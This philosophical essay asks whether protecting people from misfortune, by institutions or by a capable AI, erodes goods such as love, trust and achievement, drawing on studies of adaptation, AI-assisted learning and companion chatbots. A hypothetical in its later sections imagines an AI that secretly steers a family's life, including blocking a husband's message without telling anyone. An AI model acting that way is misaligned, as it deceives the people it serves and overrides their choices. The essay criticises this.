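Tom needs more protection, but some people have too much of it, or the wrong kind. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, noted that concern for vulnerability seems central to bioethics, but that the field had done little to develop a theory of it. They distinguish three sources of vulnerability:

- *Inherent* vulnerability comes from needs that all human beings share, such as food, shelter and company.
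- *Situational* vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. Influenza is more dangerous to someone who is already in poor health, for example.
- *Pathogenic* vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability that comes from abusive relationships or injustice, or from attempts to protect people that make them more vulnerable.

Suppose that Owen, who has an intellectual disability, moves into a locked residential home because his parents are afraid of traffic and strangers. He is now very unlikely to be run over, but the move exposes him to a worse danger. He forgets how to use the bus, loses touch with neighbours who would have noticed if something was wrong, and depends on a few members of staff for almost everything. If one of them is cruel to him, he may have nobody to tell.

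In the University of Edinburgh's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers explains that looking at the sources of vulnerability may help to show who has which duties. For example, nobody is to blame for Owen's need for company, but the people who run the home are responsible for his isolation there.

The distinction is less useful for deciding which vulnerabilities to reduce, because we can't tell from the source of a vulnerability whether anything good depends on it. We should not accept every inherent vulnerability just because it is part of being human. Everyone needs food, but hunger can be prevented. Anna could lose Ruth to cancer because human beings are mortal, and doctors should still try to cure the cancer.

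Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, made an influential case against overprotection in 1972. He had visited services in Sweden and Denmark that let disabled people take more everyday risks. He argued that keeping people away from all such risks, however kindly meant, denies them dignity, an idea he called "the dignity of risk".

Owen wants to travel to work on his own. Other adults decide for themselves whether a journey is worth the risk, and respecting him means giving his judgement some weight too. Perske's argument does not depend on the fragility thesis, because it does not assume that the chance of getting lost makes a bus journey better.

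People could abuse this idea, just as they could abuse praise of vulnerability. A manager who sacks half the staff might claim to be giving the residents more dignity of risk. If Owen wants to take the bus, someone can travel with him until he knows the route, make sure he has a phone, and then let him go alone. The remaining risk is part of something he wants to do. The staff cuts, however, expose him to risks he did not choose, such as having nobody to help if he chokes at dinner, without helping him do anything he cares about.

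### Securing the conditions and leaving the activity open

These ideas suggest a rule for protecting people, which is to secure the conditions for an activity without guaranteeing that it will go well or forbidding it because it may go badly. The conditions include health, a reliable income, safety from violence and the legal freedom to leave. The rule allows the climber's rope but not the corrective harness.

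The rule is harder to apply to relational goods. Ruth is both a condition of her Sunday walks with Anna and a participant in them. A good health service makes Ruth more likely to be alive and well without interfering in the friendship. But nobody could guarantee that she will stay honest, or stay in town, without taking away her freedom to do otherwise. We can still apply the rule, but only if we distinguish between protecting Ruth and controlling her.

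Ines wants to climb a peak where one climber in fifty dies. Under the rule, she should have accurate weather forecasts, sound equipment and some chance of rescue, and then be free to go. Herington observes that people usually enjoy feeling at risk only when the danger is simulated or fairly small. Ines's danger is real and large, which is a reason to check that she understands it. But Nussbaum lists a life of normal length as a capability, and people may choose not to use a capability.

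The porter who carries Ines's tent crosses the same ice, but he goes because he has no other way to feed his family. In Wolff and de-Shalit's terms, he risks one functioning to secure another. Banning him from the mountain would leave his family hungry. He needs insurance, better pay and other work he could take, so that he climbs only if he wants to.

Ines's case also shows a weakness in the rule. If she dies, she loses the conditions for everything else she might have done, so leaving one activity open can destroy what the rule was meant to secure. As the risk of death rises, it seems reasonable to require stronger evidence that she understands the odds. It also seems reasonable to close a route if rescuers would probably die on it too. Beyond that, the choice should be hers.

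Grace wants to marry Paul, who has already left two wives. Her sister expects him to leave Grace too. Nobody should forbid the marriage, and nobody could guarantee its success without doing to Paul what Sofia's drug would have done to Daniel. But the law can ensure that Grace can own property, earn a living and get a divorce. Nussbaum's list includes security against domestic violence, so the police should protect Grace if Paul hits her, though they can't stop him from losing interest in her. In a country where wives who leave lose their homes and children, Grace would risk far more by marrying him, and the extra risk would not make their marriage any better.

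Some couples might object that an easy way out makes marriage a weaker commitment. They may want to show trust by sharing everything and depending on each other completely, as the shopkeeper does by leaving his assistant alone with the till. This wish is reasonable, and Nussbaum's threshold allows most of it. Grace may invest all her savings in Paul's restaurant, but the law should not let her sign away her right to leave, or her right to a basic income if she leaves. Paul can also be more confident that she stays out of love if she could afford to go.

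The rule works least well for young children. Adults can usually meet the conditions for an activity before they start it, but children acquire many of those conditions by doing things. They become strong and careful partly by climbing trees, and they learn to make up after a quarrel by having quarrels. They also cannot weigh serious risks for themselves. Governments do not let six-year-olds decide whether to go to school, because skipping it might leave them with far fewer choices as adults. Nussbaum accepts that for children the aim may have to be functioning, not just capability.

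For a young child, it makes sense to sort dangers by whether she could recover from them. Her parents should keep her away from deep water, fast traffic and adults who would hurt her. They can let her fall off a low branch, lose at chess and find out that her best friend prefers someone else. As she gets older, they should let her decide more for herself, so that by fifteen she might cycle to school with a helmet and good brakes. How much children gain from small falls and disappointments is a factual question, and many parents hold firm opinions about it without much evidence.

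## What studies find when people face hardship or are shielded from it

Researchers can test whether small falls and disappointments make people more resilient and whether great misfortunes do lasting harm, but they cannot test in the same way whether risk is part of what makes a good valuable. Suppose a study found that couples who had nursed each other through an illness were closer afterwards than couples who had stayed healthy. This would suggest that illness can help a marriage, but not that the marriage is worth more because one spouse might die.

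Much of the evidence is also about life satisfaction, meaning how well people think their lives are going, rather than flourishing in Aristotle's sense.

### Recovery after loss

Many psychologists used to think that each person has a "set-point" of happiness and returns to it after both good and bad events. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* reviews this theory. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that the return is quick, complete and inevitable. If so, a widow would soon be as happy as she was before her husband died.

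Most of the evidence for this came from comparing different people at a single time. One of the most cited studies looked at lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries. Such a comparison cannot show how happy anyone was before the win or the injury.

Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can compare people's lives before and after something goes wrong. The American psychologist Richard Lucas used two large ones, from Germany and Britain, to study disability. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Their life satisfaction dropped and then recovered very little. Across this group and a smaller British one, the drops ranged from 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations. A drop of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth.

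Lucas and several colleagues also studied unemployment, using fifteen years of German data on more than 24,000 people. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs, and on average it recovered only partly, even after they found new work. Widowed people recovered gradually, over about seven years according to *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, and some may never have recovered completely. Lucas concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter", as quoted in *Reactions to macro-level shocks*.

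Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make unemployment look more harmful than it is. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how the economists Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew dealt with this by studying workers whose companies had closed. A company rarely closes because one employee is unhappy, and these workers' life satisfaction fell too. Richter, Brähler and colleagues (2020), in *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, followed East Germans for twenty years and also found lasting effects on life satisfaction.

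Widows and widowers may still miss their spouse after their general satisfaction has recovered. *Home Alone*, a study of how widows spend their time, cites research by Yang and Gu, who found that loneliness becomes less likely over the years but remains more common among widowed people than among couples for a remarkably long time. It also cites researchers who found that widowed people with more support from friends and family were less lonely, but who doubted that more support alone would solve the problem. These findings fit the idea that a new friendship cannot replace an old one, though loneliness may also have more ordinary causes, such as having nobody to eat with.

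The panel studies fit Aristotle's view that people recover slowly from great misfortunes, if at all. They do not refute the Stoics, who never claimed that ordinary people take unemployment calmly and would say that the unemployed Germans were mistaken in thinking their lives had got worse. Complete recovery would not have proved the Stoics right either, because a father who feels as satisfied as ever ten years after his daughter's death may still believe, correctly, that he has lost someone irreplaceable. The findings are stronger evidence against the modern idea that people need little protection from misfortune because they soon get used to it.

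### Whether hardship makes people stronger

Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver (2010) produced the best-known evidence that some hardship is good for people. They asked more than 2,000 Americans which of 37 kinds of bad event had happened to them. People who had been through some of these events were more satisfied with life and less distressed than people who had been through many or none. They also seemed to cope better when something else went wrong.

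Later laboratory work had similar results. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, a paper on trauma and memory, reports that people with a moderate history of adversity rated the pain as milder in a cold-pressor test, which usually means holding a hand in icy water. Their hearts and blood vessels also showed less sign of threat during a stressful intelligence test.

These results are suggestive, but people were not randomly assigned to misfortune. Those who report no bad events are unusual and may differ from everyone else in other ways. Some may be very young or forgetful. Others may have had few people to lose, so their lower satisfaction might come from isolation rather than a lack of hardship. The "moderate" group in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* was also very broad, ranging from one serious misfortune to nine.

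More recent work is less encouraging. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* found that people who had been through more bad events tended to have more symptoms of depression, lower life satisfaction and poorer quality of life. The pattern was stronger among women.

Many survivors of illness or disaster nevertheless say that the experience changed them for the better. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, and they have usually measured it by asking people how much they have changed since the event. This is hard to judge accurately. A man who has recovered from cancer may say that it brought him closer to his brother. To be right, he has to remember how close they were before, compare that with how close they are now, and work out how much of the difference the cancer caused. He also has a strong reason to hope that something good came of the illness, and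 if he remembers the old relationship as colder than it was, he will report growth that never happened.

A safer method is to ask people the same questions at different times and compare their answers. *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* used both methods with stem-cell transplant patients. The measurements taken over time showed more decline than growth. The researchers suggest that remembered growth partly reflects how people interpret what happened to them, since patients who avoid thinking about a painful experience have less chance to see it in a better light. A kinder interpretation may be valuable in itself, but it is not the same as becoming wiser or closer to family.

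*Does growth require suffering?*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann, combined 122 studies that had followed people over time. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of control over one's life tended to improve somewhat after both bad and good events. The researchers found "no general evidence" that bad events have the stronger effect. In studies with a comparison group, people who had not been through the event had usually changed in much the same way, so some of the apparent growth may come with age.

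Two of the same researchers, Mangelsdorf and Eid, had already proposed an explanation in *What makes a thriver?* (2015). They argue that growth depends less on whether an event is good or bad than on how people deal with it. They think it helps to find meaning in the event, feel positive emotions and have supportive relationships. If they are right about relationships, people need at least one important external good to benefit much from losing another, so Hecuba, who no longer trusted anyone, was very poorly placed to grow.

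People can therefore become stronger without suffering first, and suffering does not reliably make them stronger. These findings do not settle how many small setbacks a child needs. Most of the events studied are far worse than losing at chess or falling from a low branch, and we can learn little from bereaved adults about how such setbacks affect children.

### What people can do after an AI has helped them

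Experiments with AI are a better test of whether difficulty builds ability, because researchers can randomly assign who faces difficulty. The difficulties are also mild, unlike bereavement.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), describes the largest school experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. PsyPost reports that about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, another with a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, that had instructions meant to protect their learning, and a third without AI.

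An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and those with the tutor did 127 per cent better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. The chatbot seems to have helped them do well in practice without teaching them to do the work themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tutor's safeguards prevented part of this harm.

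Liu and colleagues found a similar effect after sessions of only about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, one group of adults solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while another group had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent in the other group. They also skipped 20 per cent, against 11 per cent, which suggests they had become quicker to give up.

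The first comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers. To avoid this, a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in unaided performance shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent. The gap in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance, so the effect on performance is better supported than the effect on persistence. Participants also received the same pay however well they did, so they had less reason to persist than a student with an examination to pass.

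How people used the AI seemed to matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues asked the participants in the second experiment about this and compared their results on the final, unaided problems:

| How people used the AI | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all, although they could | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no AI | 77% | 7% |

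People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but its three easy problems could not have shown much about their ability or patience.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 17 per cent lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Some had spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

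Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations or only asking about concepts. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 per cent for these three, and between 24 and 39 per cent for the other three, which included handing the whole task over. Only about two dozen people had the assistant, so each average comes from a handful of programmers. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

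*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, supports this explanation. People who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more. Once the researchers controlled for effort and initial ability, how often people had asked the AI for help made no difference to their improvement.

None of this shows that whole populations are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments in which people's unaided ability stayed flat or fell after AI help, and notes that the results vary greatly with how the help is designed. Companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it, which researchers can measure only in experiments with small groups. There are some signs of a wider problem, including the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*,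 discussed in FutureEd's *From the Field*. Losing a skill, such as shoeing a horse, also matters less if people no longer need it.

People in these experiments learned from the chance of getting something wrong, but they were never in danger. The results therefore support leaving students some problems to solve, but not leaving anyone exposed to poverty or disease.

### Chatbots and loneliness

An AI companion might protect people from loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything the person liked.

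On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes. People who used voice were a little less lonely than people who typed, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and this advantage faded among heavier users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

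Participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues set only a daily minimum and let participants choose how much more to use it, so people who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may have talked to it more.

Later trials added the missing comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or partner, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that after three weeks the two groups, 183 people in all, showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. The word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

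In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 new students spent two weeks texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts their improvement at about 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the chatbot group. The researchers had paired these students with strangers at random, and a partner could have been dull or slow to reply.

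In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warmer chatbot would help more. They altered an AI model's internal workings to make its replies more or less like those of someone seeking a friendship, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version or another every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the friendlier versions much more engaging. Most of this advantage disappeared by the twentieth conversation, but people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot as the month went on. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

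The friendlier versions did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. People who spent the month discussing personal matters finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to justify recommending one topic over the other. The trial suggests that people can become attached to a companion without getting much of what they hope for from a friend.

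A month may be too short to see the main effects. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed heavily involved with their chatbots tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers linked statistically mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The questionnaire covered several aspects of a thriving life, so it measures flourishing somewhat better than a single question about satisfaction would. But the links were weak, and the researchers measured time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to go out less, rather than the reverse.

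The trials do not rule out that AI companions help some people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research, including an experiment, in which companions reduced loneliness. A housebound person with nobody to text may benefit more than a student surrounded by other students. On the present evidence, though, a chatbot is a poor substitute for human company when that is available.

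### When a company withdraws a companion

A person can lose an AI companion, because the company it depends on can change it or switch it off. It can still seem safer than a friend, because it will not fall ill, move abroad or become corrupt.

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role play from its AI companion app, Replika, for users everywhere. Italy's data protection authority had already ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, after reports that it let children see sexual content. About half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, which now answered sexual advances with "let's change the subject".

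De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Before the change, users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they wrote about 60 positive and 141 negative ones, many of them sad, angry or afraid, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of the previous year. In late March, Luka let existing users restore their old companions.

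The same researchers asked 101 users about the relationships in their lives. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things, and expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite car or game character but less than a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from online fan communities, so the answers describe devoted users, not everyone who has tried the app.

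People also became attached to an AI that its maker had not designed as a companion. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model, with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as a friend and "cried all morning". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent mentioned depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign are likely to feel more strongly than other users.

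OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but kept it in ChatGPT for only about six more months. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could still be about 100,000 people. A psychologist quoted in the article compares what some of them might go through to grief for a close friend.

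*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies changed or withdrew AI companions, on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in related Reddit forums increased immediately afterwards. Expressions of several kinds of distress increased more when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, unless users had lost their companion completely, the study included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Its results therefore describe reactions to upsetting changes and can't be used to estimate how often changes upset people.

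Many of these users had lost a companion even though the chatbot still answered them. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that people experience an update as a loss when it changes so many familiar features that they no longer recognise the companion. Lai quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Anna lost Ruth in a similar way, but Ruth changed slowly and through her own choices, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight.

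The users' grief shows how attached they were, but not that they lost a friend in Aristotle's sense, since it is doubtful that a chatbot can wish anyone well. Their losses were still real, as some people lost a daily source of comfort and some lost a partner in their work.

A withdrawn chatbot can sometimes be brought back, unlike a dead friend. When the companion app Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users Jaime Banks questioned described the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other services. A company can also give people time to prepare. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss if they knew in advance that their conversations with an AI were about to end, especially if they were strongly attached to it.

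The second time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it gave users two weeks' notice and told them that their wish for a warmer style had shaped two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who took comfort in GPT-5.1 had little time to get used to it. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

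## Would an AI that protects people from bad luck erode these goods?

Today's chatbots protect people from rather little. A much more capable AI might find a tumour before it caused symptoms, warn a shopkeeper off a ruinous loan, and stop a lorry from running a red light. Priam would have given most of his treasury for such a protector. But people who lived under one for long enough might find that they had lost some of the things they wanted it to protect. The reasoning behind this worry runs:

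1. Some goods, such as love and achievement, consist partly in exposure to loss.
2. A capable enough AI protector would remove the exposure.
3. Nothing the AI supplied in its place would make up for what people had lost.
4. So the AI would erode the goods that its makers wanted it to secure.

Line 1, the fragility thesis, holds for fewer goods than people who praise vulnerability tend to suppose. Love, trust and achievement need the outcome to depend on someone who could act otherwise, but they do not need disease or accidents. Most misfortune has no redeeming value, and a vaccine that saved a child from dying of malaria would not make anything in that child's life less valuable. An AI that prevented only losses of this kind would erode none of these goods. The argument therefore has to show that a protective AI would also take away people's chance to fail, to leave or to be left. Whether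 it would do so depends on how it protects them.

### Four ways of protecting one family

Nadia owns a bakery. She is married to Sam, and their six-year-old son, Leo, has asthma that has twice put him in hospital. An AI could protect her from bad luck in at least four ways:

- *Removing hazards.* The AI develops a cure for asthma and runs the economy well enough that nobody in Nadia's town is poor.
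- *Repairing harm afterwards.* When Leo has an attack, the AI gets the right drug to him within minutes. If the bakery fails, it pays off Nadia's debts.
- *Substituting a safe object for a risky one.* In place of Sam, the AI gives Nadia a companion that will never leave her. In place of the bakery it gives her a simulated one, and in place of Leo a robot boy who never falls ill.
- *Covert steering.* Without telling anyone, the AI sends customers to the bakery whenever takings fall, filters the air in Leo's classroom, and blocks a message to Sam from an old girlfriend.

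| | The marriage | The bakery | The sick child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazards | Survives, and Sam can still leave. | Survives, and customers can still go elsewhere. | Leo is well. |
| Repairing harm | Survives, but if Sam leaves, the AI cannot repair the loss. | Survives, unless the repair makes failure cost nothing. | Leo recovers, after a bad night. |
| Substituting | Ends. Nadia has company. | Ends. Nadia has a pastime. | Nadia has lost her son. |
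| Covert steering | Continues, but no longer depends on Sam. | Continues, but its success is partly fake. | Leo is well, and his parents do not know why. |

Prevention is better than repair for Leo, since an asthma attack is terrifying even if he recovers by morning. Repair is better for Nadia's bakery. To prevent the business from failing, the AI would have to arrange for people to buy bread they did not much want. If it instead clears her debts after the bakery fails, the result still depends on Nadia and her customers, and she can afford to try again. Bankruptcy law already does something similar. But the AI would go too far if it also gave back every pound and every early morning she had put into the business, because she would then have risked nothing on it.

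Replacing something is harmless when it is only a means. Nadia could swap a wood-fired oven for an electric one that never burned the loaves and lose nothing that matters. But she loves Sam, who is more than a means to her. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) reviews research on what AI companions leave out, including the sacrifices people make for each other. One partner drives to the airport despite hating driving, or moves to another city for the other's career. A companion that needs nothing gives Nadia no chance to make such sacrifices. It also protects only Nadia from loss, since Sam loses her if she comes to prefer the companion.

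Covert steering is harder to judge, because Nadia's life would feel the same as a life of ordinary good luck. In Leo's case the main objection is that the secrecy could be dangerous. His parents might think he had outgrown his asthma and take him to stay on a farm that the AI could not reach. The marriage is more puzzling. If the old girlfriend's message had been lost by accident, nobody would think less of Sam's faithfulness, so it is not obvious why it should matter that an AI blocked it.

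If Sam had gone looking for her himself, an accident would not have stopped him. The AI would have found another way to keep him at home, so he would have stayed married whatever he chose.

### Help that leaves people's choices in charge

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the clearest account of this problem. It begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about advanced AI, used to think this principle rested on respect for the past, which seemed foolish because later judges know more. He was impressed to learn that its main purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. Judges who follow precedent provide that predictability rather than trying to make every life go as well as possible.

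He thinks very strong help can do two kinds of damage. It can cut the link between what people choose and what happens to them. It can also seem so reliable that people stop using their own strength, as some children of very rich parents do. In the experiments, people did worse on their own after an AI had done their work, which suggests that the second kind can happen on a small scale too.

Yudkowsky uses an imagined AI to explain how help can stop a person's efforts from affecting what they end up with. The AI's goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750 unaided, so it gives them $250. One could say that the person made 99.975 per cent of the money, or that their efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given them the whole million if they had done nothing.

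Now suppose that the AI gives the same person a flat $1,000,000 and leaves them to earn what they can. They end up with $1,999,750. This AI has helped four thousand times as much, yet Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered less, because every dollar the person earned was a dollar added. If *E* stands for earnings, the two policies leave the person with:

- top-up: the larger of *E* and $1,000,000
- flat grant: *E* + $1,000,000

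Under the top-up, working harder changes nothing until *E* passes a million. Welfare benefits that fall by a pound for every pound earned have the same flaw.

The size of the gift is therefore a poor guide to how much it interferes. Yudkowsky also imagines that the AI chose the flat grant because it had calculated that the grant would leave the person with exactly $1,999,750, the total it wanted. Had it expected them to earn less, it would have given more, and their efforts would again have made no difference. One reader of the essay suggested a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. The same question distinguishes Sam's blocked message from one that went astray by accident.

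Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the AI should keep its help secret so that people still make an effort. People can care about really steering their own lives, not just about believing that they do, as they can want a love affair with a real person rather than a convincing puppet. Nadia's case supports him, though her achievement is only partly fake. She did get up at four every morning, and her bread may be excellent. But she did not build a business that enough people chose, and she would be right to feel cheated if she learned this after twenty years.

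Yudkowsky proposes that an AI could help people by giving them a world with better rules and otherwise leaving them alone. People know that praying will not change gravity, so they learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly. If the improved rules were just as stable and easy to understand, people could use them to shape their own futures.

This fits the removal of hazards well. Ending asthma improves the rules everyone lives under, whereas guaranteeing that Nadia's bakery never fails adjusts one person's life. But if Leo were the rare child whom the cure did not help, a world that never responded to individuals would be cruel. An ambulance service combines a general rule with individual help, because everyone knows in advance that it will respond to individual emergencies. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI did it. Nadia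 presumably feels the same about her son's asthma, even though she wants to earn her customers herself.

Rules that could prevent most disasters might also be too complicated for anyone to plan around. Yudkowsky admits that modern law has this problem, since no one can know all of it.

If an AI followed his advice, love would still be exposed to loss, however safe the world became, because other people would remain free. Sam could still fall out of love, and Leo could still stop calling once he grew up. An AI might be able to predict such things without controlling them. Suppose it told Nadia on her wedding day that Sam would never leave her, and it was never wrong. Nothing would be forcing Sam to stay, and his love would be as good as if nobody had made the forecast. But Nadia would lose something, because she would be relying on the AI's report instead of taking Sam at his word. She could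 easily avoid this by asking the AI not to tell her.

### When nobody needs what people can do

Even if the AI never interfered with Nadia's customers or her marriage, it might make better bread than she does and give it away. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call one result of such automation an "achievement gap". In their view, the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person's own actions produced it, how committed they were to it, and whether they acted voluntarily. Automation mainly threatens the first three. A warehouse worker who fetches goods along a route chosen by an algorithm may end the day tired but has little to take credit for.

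Their opening example is Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won eighteen world titles at the board game Go. In 2016 he lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind. He retired three years later, saying in effect that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

Lee's loss was real, but it does not show that protecting people from bad luck erodes these goods, because AlphaGo beat him rather than protecting him from losing. An AI can open an achievement gap without making anyone safer, and it can also make people much safer without opening a gap, as a vaccine does. Lee's eighteen titles were as much his own after 2016 as before, but he had lost the standing of being the best at something, which very few people ever have.

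Ordinary work is a more serious matter, because it affects so many people. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that the thesis could mean only that some gaps will appear, or that automation will leave people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. The weaker claim is almost certainly true and not very alarming. If an AI does Nadia's tax return, it opens a gap that she will not mind and gives her more time for baking. If it devises the recipes, sets the prices and tells her when to take the loaves out, the gap is in the work she cares about most. The stronger claim is difficult to establish, partly because people could find achievements outside work, as Danaher and Nyholm themselves suggest, through activities such as sport, art, hobbies and family projects.

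In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. "Shallow" redundancy means that machines do all the paid work, and people could respond by learning to use their leisure well. "Deep" redundancy would affect leisure too. People would have no practical reason to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI could edit new skills straight into their brains.

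One answer is that people can choose to do things the hard way. *Book Review*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of Everest, where climbers could already hire a helicopter but everyone knows that would be cheating. Bostrom calls tasks that people or machines set up to give someone a challenge "artificial purpose". Some ways of creating it are a little silly, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs the mountain, so that the climb does some good. A football match that a whole town cares about is a more natural case, because the players can delight or disappoint people and nobody has to be in danger.

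Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the protection would not operate, for people who want real danger. The reviewer likes the idea but points out that a climber who has fallen into a crevasse may change her mind and call for help. Unless everyone had agreed beforehand on what should happen then, her rescuers would not know whether to come.

Rescuers should come when a climber calls for help. She has already given up the climb, so rescuing her doesn't deprive her of an achievement. A rule that left her to die would protect only other climbers' wish to know that nobody would save them, and that is not worth a life. It might be reasonable to let adults go where no rescue is possible, as sailors and polar explorers have long done, but it is much less reasonable to have a rescuer who could help refuse to do so.

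Another answer in Bostrom's book is that people can live meaningfully by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it. He is replying to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory requires a meaningful life to add value to the world. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but notes that Bostrom does not defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom also does not say how to weigh a loss of meaning against the pleasure and beauty his utopia would contain.

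An Aristotelian could accept part of this answer and improve on it. For Aristotle, flourishing consists in activity, so only admiring good things would not be enough. But he thinks the best activities do not need evils to fight, which is why he ranks honouring someone above punishing a thief. In a world without hunger or disease, people could still talk, make music, bring up children and try to understand things, and Nadia would lose very little if she never again had to be brave in a hospital corridor.

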